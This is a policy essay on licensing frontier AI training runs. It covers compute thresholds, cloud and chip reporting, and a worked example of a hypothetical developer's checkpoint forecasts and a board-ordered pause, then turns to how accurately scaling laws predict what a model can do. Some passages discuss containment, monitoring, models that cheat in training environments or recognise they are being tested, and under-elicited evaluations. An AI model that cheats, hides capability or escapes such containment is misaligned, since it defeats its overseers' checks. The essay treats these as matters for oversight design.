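Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, because post-training computation was growing so fast that it would soon rival pretraining, and developers would then have to enlarge the whole run to keep improving their models. But other leading models besides GPT-5 also used less computation than the largest runs. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year, while most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much as GPT-4 had.

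The shift also affects which computation a law should count. In 2024, when post-training usually made up a small part of total training computation, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because developers fine-tune each model so often that measuring every version would be burdensome. By July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported, industry observers put post-training at 10% to 20% of the total and rising. Under a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer planning 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would need a license only if the law counted both.

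Ball and Ramakrishnan raise further questions that a statute would have to answer. Training often fails partway and resumes from an earlier checkpoint, so the law would need to say whether the repeated work counts. If a future model goes on learning after its release, its training may never end. A developer might also use a licensed model to discover a more efficient design and then train a successor below the threshold. They think these questions can be answered, but they expect different states to answer them differently and companies to exploit the gaps.

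### Computation spent when people use the model

OpenAI's o1 introduced another difficulty because it works through a problem at length before answering and reliably does better on many tasks when it has more time. Larkfield could therefore improve its results after training by giving the model more computation for each question, without changing the weights. A company could also set hundreds of small models to work on one task. A training license would not cover either step unless the regulator attached conditions on how the models were used.

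In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) considered what would happen if larger pretraining runs stopped producing better models. Regulators would lose a convenient way to predict progress, and more companies might catch up with the leaders because the necessary chips would become cheaper. He suggested that regulators who could not watch every company might instead watch the techniques that drive progress. He also expected large companies to look for new ways to use computing power to make models more capable, which would preserve their advantage.

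Caputo wrote this in January 2025, and the second possibility looks closer to what happened. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning both use a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers only five top developers. A compute threshold would therefore probably still catch the most expensive frontier runs, but it would be much less reliable for cheaper runs that build on them.

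According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers rely on training computation mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. This matters more for a training license than for rules about finished models, because a regulator can consider a finished model's test results along with its FLOP count, as the European Union does when it designates a model below its threshold as a systemic risk.

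### How many runs would need a license

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. According to Epoch AI, developers trained two models with more than 10^23 operations in 2020 and released more than 40 in 2023.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will pass the thresholds now in use. They projected that the world's total AI computation would grow about fourfold a year, estimated the share that would go to training, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations (median 165) and 45 to 148 trained with more than 10^26 (median 81). The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. In April 2025, only two publicly available models were above 10^26.

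Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and also forecast rapid growth, from about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 to more than 200 by the start of 2030. At that rate, developers would start an average of more than one covered run a week between those dates. The forecasts for 2030 ranged from 61 models if investment stalled to 528 if it boomed.

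Neither forecast directly gives the number of license applications. Both leave out failed runs and models that developers never announce, which a training license would also cover. But many of the models they count will come from companies outside the United States, which a U.S. license might not cover. Both forecasts also predate GPT-5 and extrapolate from earlier trends, so a lasting shift toward smaller runs would make them too high.

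These numbers affect how many staff a regulator would need. An agency could examine a few runs a year in depth, but if it received one or two applications a week, it might approve routine cases after little more than checking the paperwork.

Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest run to date. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay roughly constant. But it would be awkward for a training license, because a developer may not know how large its rivals' runs are, and the regulator would have to publish the current threshold. Also, if someone trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, Larkfield's run would no longer be covered, even though it would be no safer.

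A minimum cost has a similar effect. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would already have been stricter. As computing became cheaper, the effective threshold in operations would have kept rising.

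### A trigger based on the company

Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan would rather regulate AI companies than individual models. They wrote their paper before Ball joined the White House science office. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. They take no position on what covered companies should have to do, but mention options ranging from publishing information to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants.

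This spending trigger avoids most of the arguments about counting operations. It applies whether Larkfield gets its results from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a new algorithm. The regulator could also examine company-wide practices, such as whether Larkfield protects its algorithmic secrets or screens new employees for potential saboteurs. Spending also includes experiments, which a per-run threshold leaves out. According to Epoch AI, experiments used most of OpenAI's computation in 2024. Renting chips for Larkfield's run alone would cost more than $600 million, so its total research budget would probably exceed $1 billion.

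Companies might try to stay under a spending limit by splitting their spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier, and courts and banking regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one. They are more worried about dangerous abilities spreading to developers far behind the frontier, whose budgets would be well below any sensible limit, and they admit they have no very good answer for them.

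A spending trigger is also a weak basis for a training license because it identifies the company but not the run that needs approval. If every experiment at a covered company required permission, officials would spend most of their time on harmless ones, and if none did, the law would license only the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid that would cover any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. A regulator could then supervise the company's later runs, but the first would go ahead without review. It might work better to use spending to decide which companies need a license and a high compute threshold to decide which of their runs need individual approval.

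### Reports from cloud providers

Outsiders cannot reliably work out the size of a training run from the finished model. In a list whose newest entries date from mid-2025, Epoch AI estimates that 33 models took at least 10^25 operations to train, but it rates only nine of those estimates as high-precision. It could not rule out that another 22 models also reached that level. When Epoch AI used test scores to estimate the computation for models whose true figure it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the true figure. A regulator would therefore need information from inside the industry.

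Cloud providers are the most convenient source of information. They already bill by the chip-hour, and Pistillo and colleagues note that a few large companies dominate the cloud market. If Larkfield rents its cluster, the provider would know months ahead that 100,000 chips were reserved from 1 March, and the law could require it to ask Larkfield for its license. Some leading developers rely mainly on rented capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

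The method is weaker for companies such as Google, which trains models in its own data centers and would have to report on itself. A developer could also split a run among several providers. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explaining that no single cluster had enough capacity to train GPT-4.5, so the company used several. If three providers each supplied 10,000 chips for a run of 10^26 operations, each would handle about 3.3 × 10^25 and might see nothing to report. The regulator would have to collect reports well below the licensing threshold and add them up by customer, including customers that use shell companies.

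A bill for chip-hours does not show what the chips were used for. A company that rents 30,000 chips for three months may be training a model or running an existing one to answer customers' questions. Officials would have to ask the company which it was doing and then check the answer.

### Chip records, inspections and whistleblowers

Manufacturers and wholesalers could report AI chip purchases to a register, so that the regulator would know where large clusters might be. The register would have to cover far more than the leading developers, because most AI computing probably goes to other users, according to Epoch AI. It would also need updating when owners resell or move their chips. Some researchers have proposed chips that keep logs and report securely how much training they have done. Pistillo and colleagues describe this as a way to verify a developer's claims, but it would work only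 if owners could not tamper with the logs.

Inspectors could compare a license with what is happening on site. Larkfield expects its cluster to run at a third of its peak speed, slightly less than the table above assumes, so its license would describe a run of 104 days. If the run started on 1 March and continued at a steady rate, it should have completed about 1.3 × 10^26 operations by 15 April, 45 days later. An inspector could check the job schedules, power records and saved checkpoints against that figure. A much higher number would suggest that Larkfield was training a larger model than the one it had described. Inspections work well for companies that have applied for a license, but officials would need a reason to visit a company that hasn't.

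An employee might report an unlicensed run. A frontier run involves many engineers, and to recognize a violation they would need to know only whether the company has a license, not whether the model is dangerous. The law could protect employees who report violations and perhaps pay them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. But a small, loyal team might keep quiet, and a company could tell its staff that the run was below the licensing threshold. Only the few people who knew how much computation the run used in total could contradict it.

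If the law also required proof of a training license at release, an unlicensed model would be hard to sell openly in the United States. This would deter companies that wanted ordinary customers, but it would do little about a company that used its model only in-house.

### Runs moved abroad

A licensing law that applied only to clusters on American soil would miss training runs abroad. Larkfield's staff in California could rent 100,000 chips in a country without such a law and train the same model there remotely. Pistillo and colleagues warn that cloud providers might move abroad as well.

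Congress could instead require a license from any American company, or any company that American owners control, wherever it trains. Larkfield would then gain nothing by renting abroad unless it also moved its headquarters, its owners and perhaps its staff. Regulators would still find training abroad harder to check, since they could not inspect a foreign site without the host government's agreement. An American cloud provider with data centers overseas could report training runs there, but a foreign provider might refuse.

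The law would not reach a foreign developer with no American business, but the United States could still try to limit its access to chips. As Caputo describes, a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have limited most countries to about 50,000 advanced chips unless the buyers met security requirements. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Even under that limit, a country could have had enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations, which 50,000 H100s could complete in about 58 days. To prevent developers from avoiding the license requirement by leaving the United States, chip limits would have to be much tighter, or host countries would have to require licenses of their own.

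## What would an applicant have to predict before training?

An applicant for a training license would have to estimate what the model will be able to do at each stage of training and how far off those estimates could be, and explain what the applicant will do if they turn out wrong. Few licensing proposals describe these requirements in detail. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 report that adapts the approval process for new aircraft designs to AI, has the fullest account.

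### Five phases with gates between them

In this scheme, an imagined agency in the Department of Energy, the Federal AI Administration, oversees any model that a company plans to train with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting pretraining and fine-tuning together. Development has five phases, separated by "gates" where the agency must approve a document or an action before the company can continue.

- Ideation: The company collects ideas for its next model and discusses informally with the agency which designs it could later show to be safe. It then reports how much computation it plans to use, and most projects leave the process here because they are too small.
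- Before training: The company applies for a training authorization. A board of agency officials and independent machine learning experts checks the application, and the company may start the run only after the agency grants it.
- Training: Inspectors follow the run. Meanwhile the company and the agency agree on a list of requirements for release and a plan of experiments to test each one. The company submits both documents with the finished model.
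- Compliance showing and finding: The company runs the experiments and argues from the results that the model meets the requirements. The agency has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments, and decides whether the company may release it and for which uses.
- Post-deployment: The company tests the model again as people find ways to get more out of it, reports incidents and admits inspectors.

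After the second phase, the company needs a training license. *Certified Safe* allows that a first version of the regime might require approval only before release, and add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves. Security would then be the main reason for the training license, but the board would look most closely at the company's predictions of the model's abilities, because the level of security the run needs depends on those predictions.

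### The five parts of the application

The model details cover the architecture, the training data, the planned uses and anything else that affects performance. The company marks what it considers a trade secret. The training timeline gives the exact number of operations, with separate entries for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both parts mostly describe decisions the company has already made.

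For the checkpoint capability estimates, the company decides when it will save checkpoints and predicts how each one will score on particular tests. It gives each prediction a tolerance range to allow for chance and its own uncertainty. It also has to justify the numbers, for example by using a scaling law to estimate the model's prediction error after a given amount of computation, then using results from earlier models to convert that error into test scores. *Certified Safe* concedes that this method may miss abilities that appear abruptly. The board will probably refuse the application if it cannot verify that the company's reasoning is sound. For an unusual design, it may accept wide ranges that the company would then refine during training.

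The more capable the company expects the model to be, and the more novel its abilities, the more precautions the agency will ask for. One of them is frequent testing, which the company can do in layers, with small tests very often, larger ones less often and the full set on a regular schedule. Frequent testing matters because Larkfield's cluster would complete about 2 × 10^25 operations in a week, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives as the total for GPT-4's training. All the measures must be in place on the first day of the run. They must also include a "safety buffer", meaning that they would hold against a model somewhat more capable than the company predicts.

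The last part, site security, works the same way. The agency could inspect each data center for each run, or certify a site in advance for models up to a certain level. The level would depend on which attackers the site can keep out, from moderately skilled criminals to foreign intelligence services. Similar rules would cover employees' credentials, the code that connects to the model, and any other place that holds the weights.

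Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, describes RAND's five-level security scale for AI developers. When he wrote in 2024, no company had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop cybercrime groups and dishonest insiders. If an agency had required that level, a company that honestly forecast a very capable model would have had nowhere to train it.

### When a result falls outside its range

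During the run, the company tests each checkpoint and compares the scores with its predicted ranges. If a score falls outside its range, the company revises its estimates for the rest of the run. *Certified Safe* does not require an explanation, because a company that could explain the result would probably have predicted it. The company can regain the board's confidence by getting the next predictions right or by showing that the unexpected ability is not very concerning.

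If the revised estimates point to a much more capable model, the company must strengthen its safeguards and security. The board can also stop the run. It might do so if the model matched the best existing systems a third of the way through training and was still improving fast, or if the board would probably have refused an application with the new estimates.

The scheme relies on these consequences to keep applicants honest. A company pays for unnecessary precautions if its prediction is too high, and risks a pause and closer supervision if it is too low. These burdens need not be equal, as a numerical example shows.

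### Larkfield's application

Larkfield files in October. It plans 2.4 × 10^26 operations of pretraining from 1 March to 23 May, and 6 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning from then until 13 June. One of its tests is a set of hacking tasks, and the score is the share of tasks the model completes. Larkfield gave its earlier models the same test after pretraining, with a little fine-tuning to bring out their abilities. The one trained with 10^26 operations scored 40%, and the scores had risen by about 20 points for every tenfold increase in computation. For a checkpoint that has used C operations, Larkfield therefore predicts:

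score = 40 + 20 × log10(C / 10^26)

For the end of pretraining, this gives 40 + 20 × log10(2.4), or about 48%. Reinforcement learning added between 8 and 16 points to the earlier models, so Larkfield adds 12 and predicts 60% for the finished model. It sets its ranges so that it expects nine in ten results to fall inside them, and makes the later ranges wider.

| Checkpoint | Operations so far | Predicted score | Range | Actual score |
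|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 7.5 × 10^25 | 38% | 32–44% | 41% |
| 22 April | 1.5 × 10^26 | 44% | 37–51% | 58% |
| 23 May, end of pretraining | 2.4 × 10^26 | 48% | 40–56% | |
| 13 June, finished model | 3 × 10^26 | 60% | 46–74% | |

The best model anyone has released scores 57%. Larkfield's predicted range for its finished model goes up to 74%, so it installs safeguards that its testers believe would contain a model scoring up to 80%, which leaves a six-point buffer. The board accepts this and the run begins.

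The March result is unremarkable. In April the half-trained model scores 58%, seven points above the top of the forecast range and already ahead of every released model. Larkfield cannot explain the jump, and it could reasonably revise the forecast in two ways. If the jump was a one-time event and the old rate resumes, the model will reach about 62% at the end of pretraining and 74% after reinforcement learning. If the rate itself has changed, the new rate is about 56 points per tenfold increase in computation, since the score rose 17 points while the computation doubled. At that rate the model would reach about 70% in May and 82% in June.

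Larkfield keeps its original margin of 14 points on each side and submits a new range for the finished model, 60% to 96%. The top of the range is 16 points above the 80% that its safeguards can handle. On 25 April the board pauses the run for 14 days while Larkfield installs stronger isolation, which moves the end of training from 13 June to 27 June. If the cluster costs $6 million a day to rent and sits idle during the pause, the delay costs $84 million.

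Suppose the stronger isolation costs $40 million whether Larkfield buys it in February or in April. Predicting a more capable model from the start would cost the company $40 million for certain, while predicting a weaker one would cost $124 million if the jump happened and nothing if it didn't. The low forecast is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a jump is below 40/124, or about 32%. A company that privately put the chance at one in five would therefore save money on average by leaving the jump out of its application, although one in five is a high probability for a dangerous surprise. To correct this, the agency could base the required safeguards on the top of the predicted range, as Larkfield did, and refuse ranges narrower than the company's past errors justify.

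The April result was found because Larkfield had chosen a hacking test and ran it properly. A jump in an ability nobody was testing would have left every score inside its range. Larkfield also does the checkpoint testing itself, and once a score nears the limit, the company has a reason not to try very hard to bring out the model's abilities. *Certified Safe* suggests that the agency repeat some of the pre-release experiments and consider keeping its selection secret. The same precaution would be useful during training.

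### Theories and track records

Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act, panels of judges would assess the applicant's plan as a whole, without a table of predicted scores. According to Mowshowitz, they would consider how well the applicant had specified the maximum abilities it intends the model to have and explained why those are safe. They would also look for a theory predicting how the abilities will develop during training, and a plan for dealing with any departure from it, including reporting it to the government and, if necessary, halting the run completely.

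Requiring a theory demands more of an applicant than requiring a set of numbers. Larkfield's formula summarizes how its earlier models did, but it doesn't explain why more computation makes a model better at hacking. The formula might be enough under *Certified Safe* if it kept working, but a judge applying the act could reasonably give it a low score. The act also lets the applicant write its own plan for responding to unexpected results, while *Certified Safe* leaves the decision to pause with the board. Mowshowitz thought the act left too much of this to the developer.

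Another factor is the applicant's "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities". Judges could measure this if companies had to keep their old forecasts. Suppose Larkfield had published ranges for 20 test scores on its earlier models, with 90% confidence in each. About 18 of the results should have fallen inside. If only 13 did, the ranges were too narrow, since a company whose 90% ranges were accurate would do that badly only about one time in 400. This calculation treats the results as independent, but an unexpectedly good model tends to beat several forecasts at once, so 20 scores from three or four models are weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be.

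Developers in the act's middle tier need no permit, but Mowshowitz noticed that their registration form includes final benchmark scores, which amount to a forecast. Suppose a developer registers a model of 5 × 10^24 operations with a predicted score of 60%, and the model reaches 75% in the third month. The developer may continue, because only a score of 80% would stop the run. Under *Certified Safe*'s ranges, the developer would probably have had to make a new forecast. An agency could easily use both a fixed limit, which identifies a dangerous level of ability whether or not the developer predicted it, and a range, which gives an earlier warning that the developer does not understand its own run.

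### California's duty to judge a model before training it

An early text of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers forecast danger without any agency to approve the result. Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about the model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one that the developer could reasonably expect to do about as well as such a model on common benchmarks. A developer planning a smaller run would therefore have had to forecast its model's benchmark performance to find out whether the law applied.

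The duty was a form of self-certification, and legislators weakened it in stages. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a spring print of the bill, changed "require" to "authorize" and renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". Developers could then choose whether to make the forecast. A developer that could show in advance that a model would not be dangerous was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Otherwise, it could still train the model if it met those duties.

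The standard of proof also changed. At first the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. A later California Legislature text asked for "reasonable assurance" instead. Both versions required the developer to leave a safety margin and consider what people might do to the model after training. Larkfield would have struggled to meet either standard. It could predict a hacking score of 60%, but to promise that no later fine-tuning would produce a hazardous ability, it would also have had to predict what other people would do.

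Later versions of the California bill dropped the forecast. In one version, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, developers would set up governance programs before training and assess the model's risks afterwards, subject to outside audit, before using or releasing it. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the final bill required a developer to have a written safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely before starting training. A late version of *SB 1047* gave the state's Attorney General access to the full protocol.

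The reason legislators dropped the duty is hard to establish. Wiener's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes that month's changes to discussions with industry, academics and open-source developers, but the risk assessment had already moved to after training by then. The sequence of amendments suggests a practical reason, though this is an inference. With each amendment, developers had to know less about the model in advance, and they could meet the remaining duties, a shutdown switch and a written protocol, before training began.

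### From notification to safety case to approval

Belfield proposes introducing training licenses in stages. Companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier run. As models become more dangerous, companies would also have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence of the abilities and risks they expect, details of their security and plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on the case, or auditors could carry out the assessment. In the last stage, the regulator would have to approve the run, as regulators already do for some biological experiments and for rocket launches. The company could not begin the run unless it satisfied the regulator that the risks were low enough.

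Belfield does not expect this to be a significant extra burden, because companies already assess risk when they plan an expensive run and would only have to meet good practice and share the result. That may be true of the notification and much of the safety case. The argument is less convincing for the approval, because the company would also face a delay and a possible refusal.

A safety case for training also differs from the usual kind. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to the deployment of a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which it defines to include designing, training and fine-tuning a model. Before training, there is no system or context of use, so the developer has to argue about the safety of the run itself.

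Engineers often draw such arguments as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. *Certified Safe* recommends a standard version, Goal Structuring Notation, for its tests after training. Larkfield could use the same method in February. Its main claim would be that the run will not cause unacceptable harm before release, and four narrower claims could support it:

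- The model's hacking score will probably stay below 74%. The evidence is the forecast.
- A model scoring up to 80% could not break out of the training environment. The evidence is a series of attempts by Larkfield's own testers and an outside firm.
- If the model exceeds its range, Larkfield will know within a week. The evidence is the testing schedule.
- Larkfield can stop the run within an hour of deciding to. The evidence is a rehearsal.

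Only the first claim depends on predicting the model's abilities, so if that forecast is wrong, the third and fourth can still limit the damage. A license needs to rely less on forecasts when the other evidence is good.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply this approach after pretraining. They call for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. On Larkfield's schedule, the document would be due around 23 May. By then, Larkfield's staff could test the pretrained model directly and would have to predict only the effect of the remaining three weeks.

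As Bu describes the guidelines, the documents cover three layers of protection. The training layer covers the data and scoring, and includes a search for practice environments where a model could cheat and a check on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. Containment covers the sandbox and surrounding systems, and monitoring covers the alarms. If someone discovers a problem that invalidates the argument, such as a new security flaw, the developer must start a prepared procedure to pause every affected run. Mowshowitz was unsure the guidelines would be enough, but thought they would be a vast improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out.

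OpenAI had already adopted a more exact stopping rule in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the concern looks like a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models. A regulator could write the same deadlines into a license and inspect the alarm logs without having to forecast anything.

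### One number for every developer

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a simpler quantity to predict. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, and commit not to exceed them until they can monitor their models better. The limits would rest on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, along with other measurements. To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text of N tokens, notes the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages:

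log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN)

A lower number means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's published figures for its own models, measured on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems. If the figures use natural logarithms, as the formula above does, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

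Perplexity suits a license application because scaling laws predict this kind of error directly, without a conversion to test scores. Larkfield could state in February the value it expected in June. But the agency could not tell from that value what the model could do. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at values of about 0.68 to 0.7, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". OpenAI also acknowledges in its post that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering perplexity. An application that reported only perplexity would leave out much of what Larkfield expects from its last three weeks of training.

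An agency also cannot compare two companies' figures directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average per token. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and its model averages 0.76, for a total of 760. Another company's software splits the same passage into 1,300 tokens. If its model predicts the passage equally well, the total is still 760 but the average is 0.58, so the model appears to be far past a limit of 0.68. A regulator could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of words or characters instead, and requiring every company to use the same test passages.

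Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would make the commitment themselves, so it would not create a license. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the proposal further on 30 November. They argued that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold should concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. A training license that followed this approach would depend less on the applicant's forecast and more on its safeguards. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring about fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. Forecasts based on data from earlier runs might then be unreliable.

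### The evidence a licensor would need

No single proposal asks for everything that an official would need to decide on Larkfield's run. Between them, they suggest that a complete application would contain the following:

- Expected abilities: predicted scores at named checkpoints, on tests that include hacking, biological weapons and acting without human control, with the data and reasoning behind each one.
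- Uncertainty: a range around every score, the probability that the result will fall inside it, and a list of dangerous abilities for which the company has no reliable test.
- The applicant's record: every forecast the company filed for its earlier models next to the actual results, including runs it abandoned.
- Worst credible case: what the model could do if it reached the top of every range at once, and if someone then fine-tuned it or gave it better tools. SB 1047's margin for later modifications was an early attempt at this.
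- Safeguards: the containment, monitoring and security already in place, the strongest model that testers believe they would hold, and the results of attempts to defeat them.
- Stopping rules: the scores and alarms that would halt the run, how quickly, who could order the halt, and what evidence the company would need before resuming.

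## How accurately can a model's abilities be predicted before it is trained?

An applicant for a training license could forecast a model's training error, its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), and the dangerous things it will be able or inclined to do. Developers predict training error well, sometimes from runs thousands of times smaller than the planned one. They predict benchmark scores less reliably. A licensing board would care most about dangerous abilities and behavior, but most methods for forecasting those start from a model that already exists.

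### Training error

Training error, which researchers call loss, is the same quantity as the log-perplexity that Pachocki proposed as a common limit, so a lower number means better predictions. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this scaling law to the results:

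L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text.
- E = 1.69 is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A = 406.4 and a = 0.34 set the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B = 410.7 and b = 0.28 set the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of training.

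Since training takes about 6ND operations, a developer who uses 20 tokens per weight spends C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, and the model has √(C/120) weights. The formula then gives these values for two runs:

| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 289 billion | 913 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 5.8 trillion | 18.3 trillion |
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| A/N^0.34 | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| B/D^0.28 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
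| Predicted loss (L) | 1.85 | 1.80 |

Ten times the computation lowers the predicted loss by about 0.05, or 2.5%. This raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the right token from about 15.7% to 16.5%.

The larger model may be much more capable even though its predicted loss is only slightly lower. Most of the loss is E, which no amount of training can remove, and small changes in the remainder can go with large changes in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their theory by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens with roughly the same amount of computation. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a gap close to the one in the table. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects,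 more than 7 points above Gopher.

Loss is also an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any dangerous skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from code that exploits security flaws, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. The model would be very much better at writing such code, but its overall loss would fall by only 0.0002, so an official could not tell from a forecast of 1.80 whether the model would improve in this way.

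### Errors in the formula

Scaling laws have sometimes misled developers. An influential 2020 study recommended that developers with ten times the computation make their models 5.5 times larger and train them on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers trained very large models on about 300 billion tokens each, and Hoffmann and colleagues later found that these models were badly undertrained. They advised increasing model size and tokens in equal proportion.

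Their own formula also contained a mistake. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of a published chart and refitted the same equation. The new fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43 and exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658. With these constants, the two runs in the table would have losses of about 1.91 and 1.88. The losses predicted by the two fits differ by 0.06 to 0.08, more than the predicted gain from ten times the computation.

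The software used to fit the Chinchilla paper's formula stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed, and the paper rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because of the early stop, the paper reported confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected fit still supports the paper's main advice to use about 20 tokens per weight, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds that advice robust. But the faulty constants went uncorrected for two years in one of the field's best-known papers, and a licensing board would have a few months to check a formula that a company had fitted to private data.

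*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, testing and curve fitting could change a study's conclusions, and that many papers left out details needed to repeat the work. According to the survey, no known procedure guarantees a good fit. The figure of 20 tokens per weight is a further assumption. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more tokens per weight because a small model is cheaper to run.

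Published results suggest that a developer can get more accurate predictions than these public formulas give by fitting a formula to its own models, data and software.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code shortly after training began, without using any results from the run. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is computation, to smaller models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The final loss almost exactly matched the prediction.

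OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks in Python. This time it used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

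To fit the curve, OpenAI needed problems that every smaller model could solve at least once given enough attempts. The method can't forecast an ability that none of the smaller models have, because there is no success rate to extrapolate. This limits its use for licensing, since a licensor would most want forecasts of those abilities.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on a task called Hindsight Neglect. The task asks whether someone made a good decision, given what they knew at the time. For instance, a woman takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5. She happens to win, but taking the bet was still a bad decision. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on this task until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI does not report having registered a forecast for the task beforehand, but extrapolating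 from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Outsiders cannot repeat these predictions, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or computation. The company chose which results to publish, so the successes may not be typical. It also registered the HumanEval forecasts during training, though it used only information it had before training began. It said it planned to register predictions for various abilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

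### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

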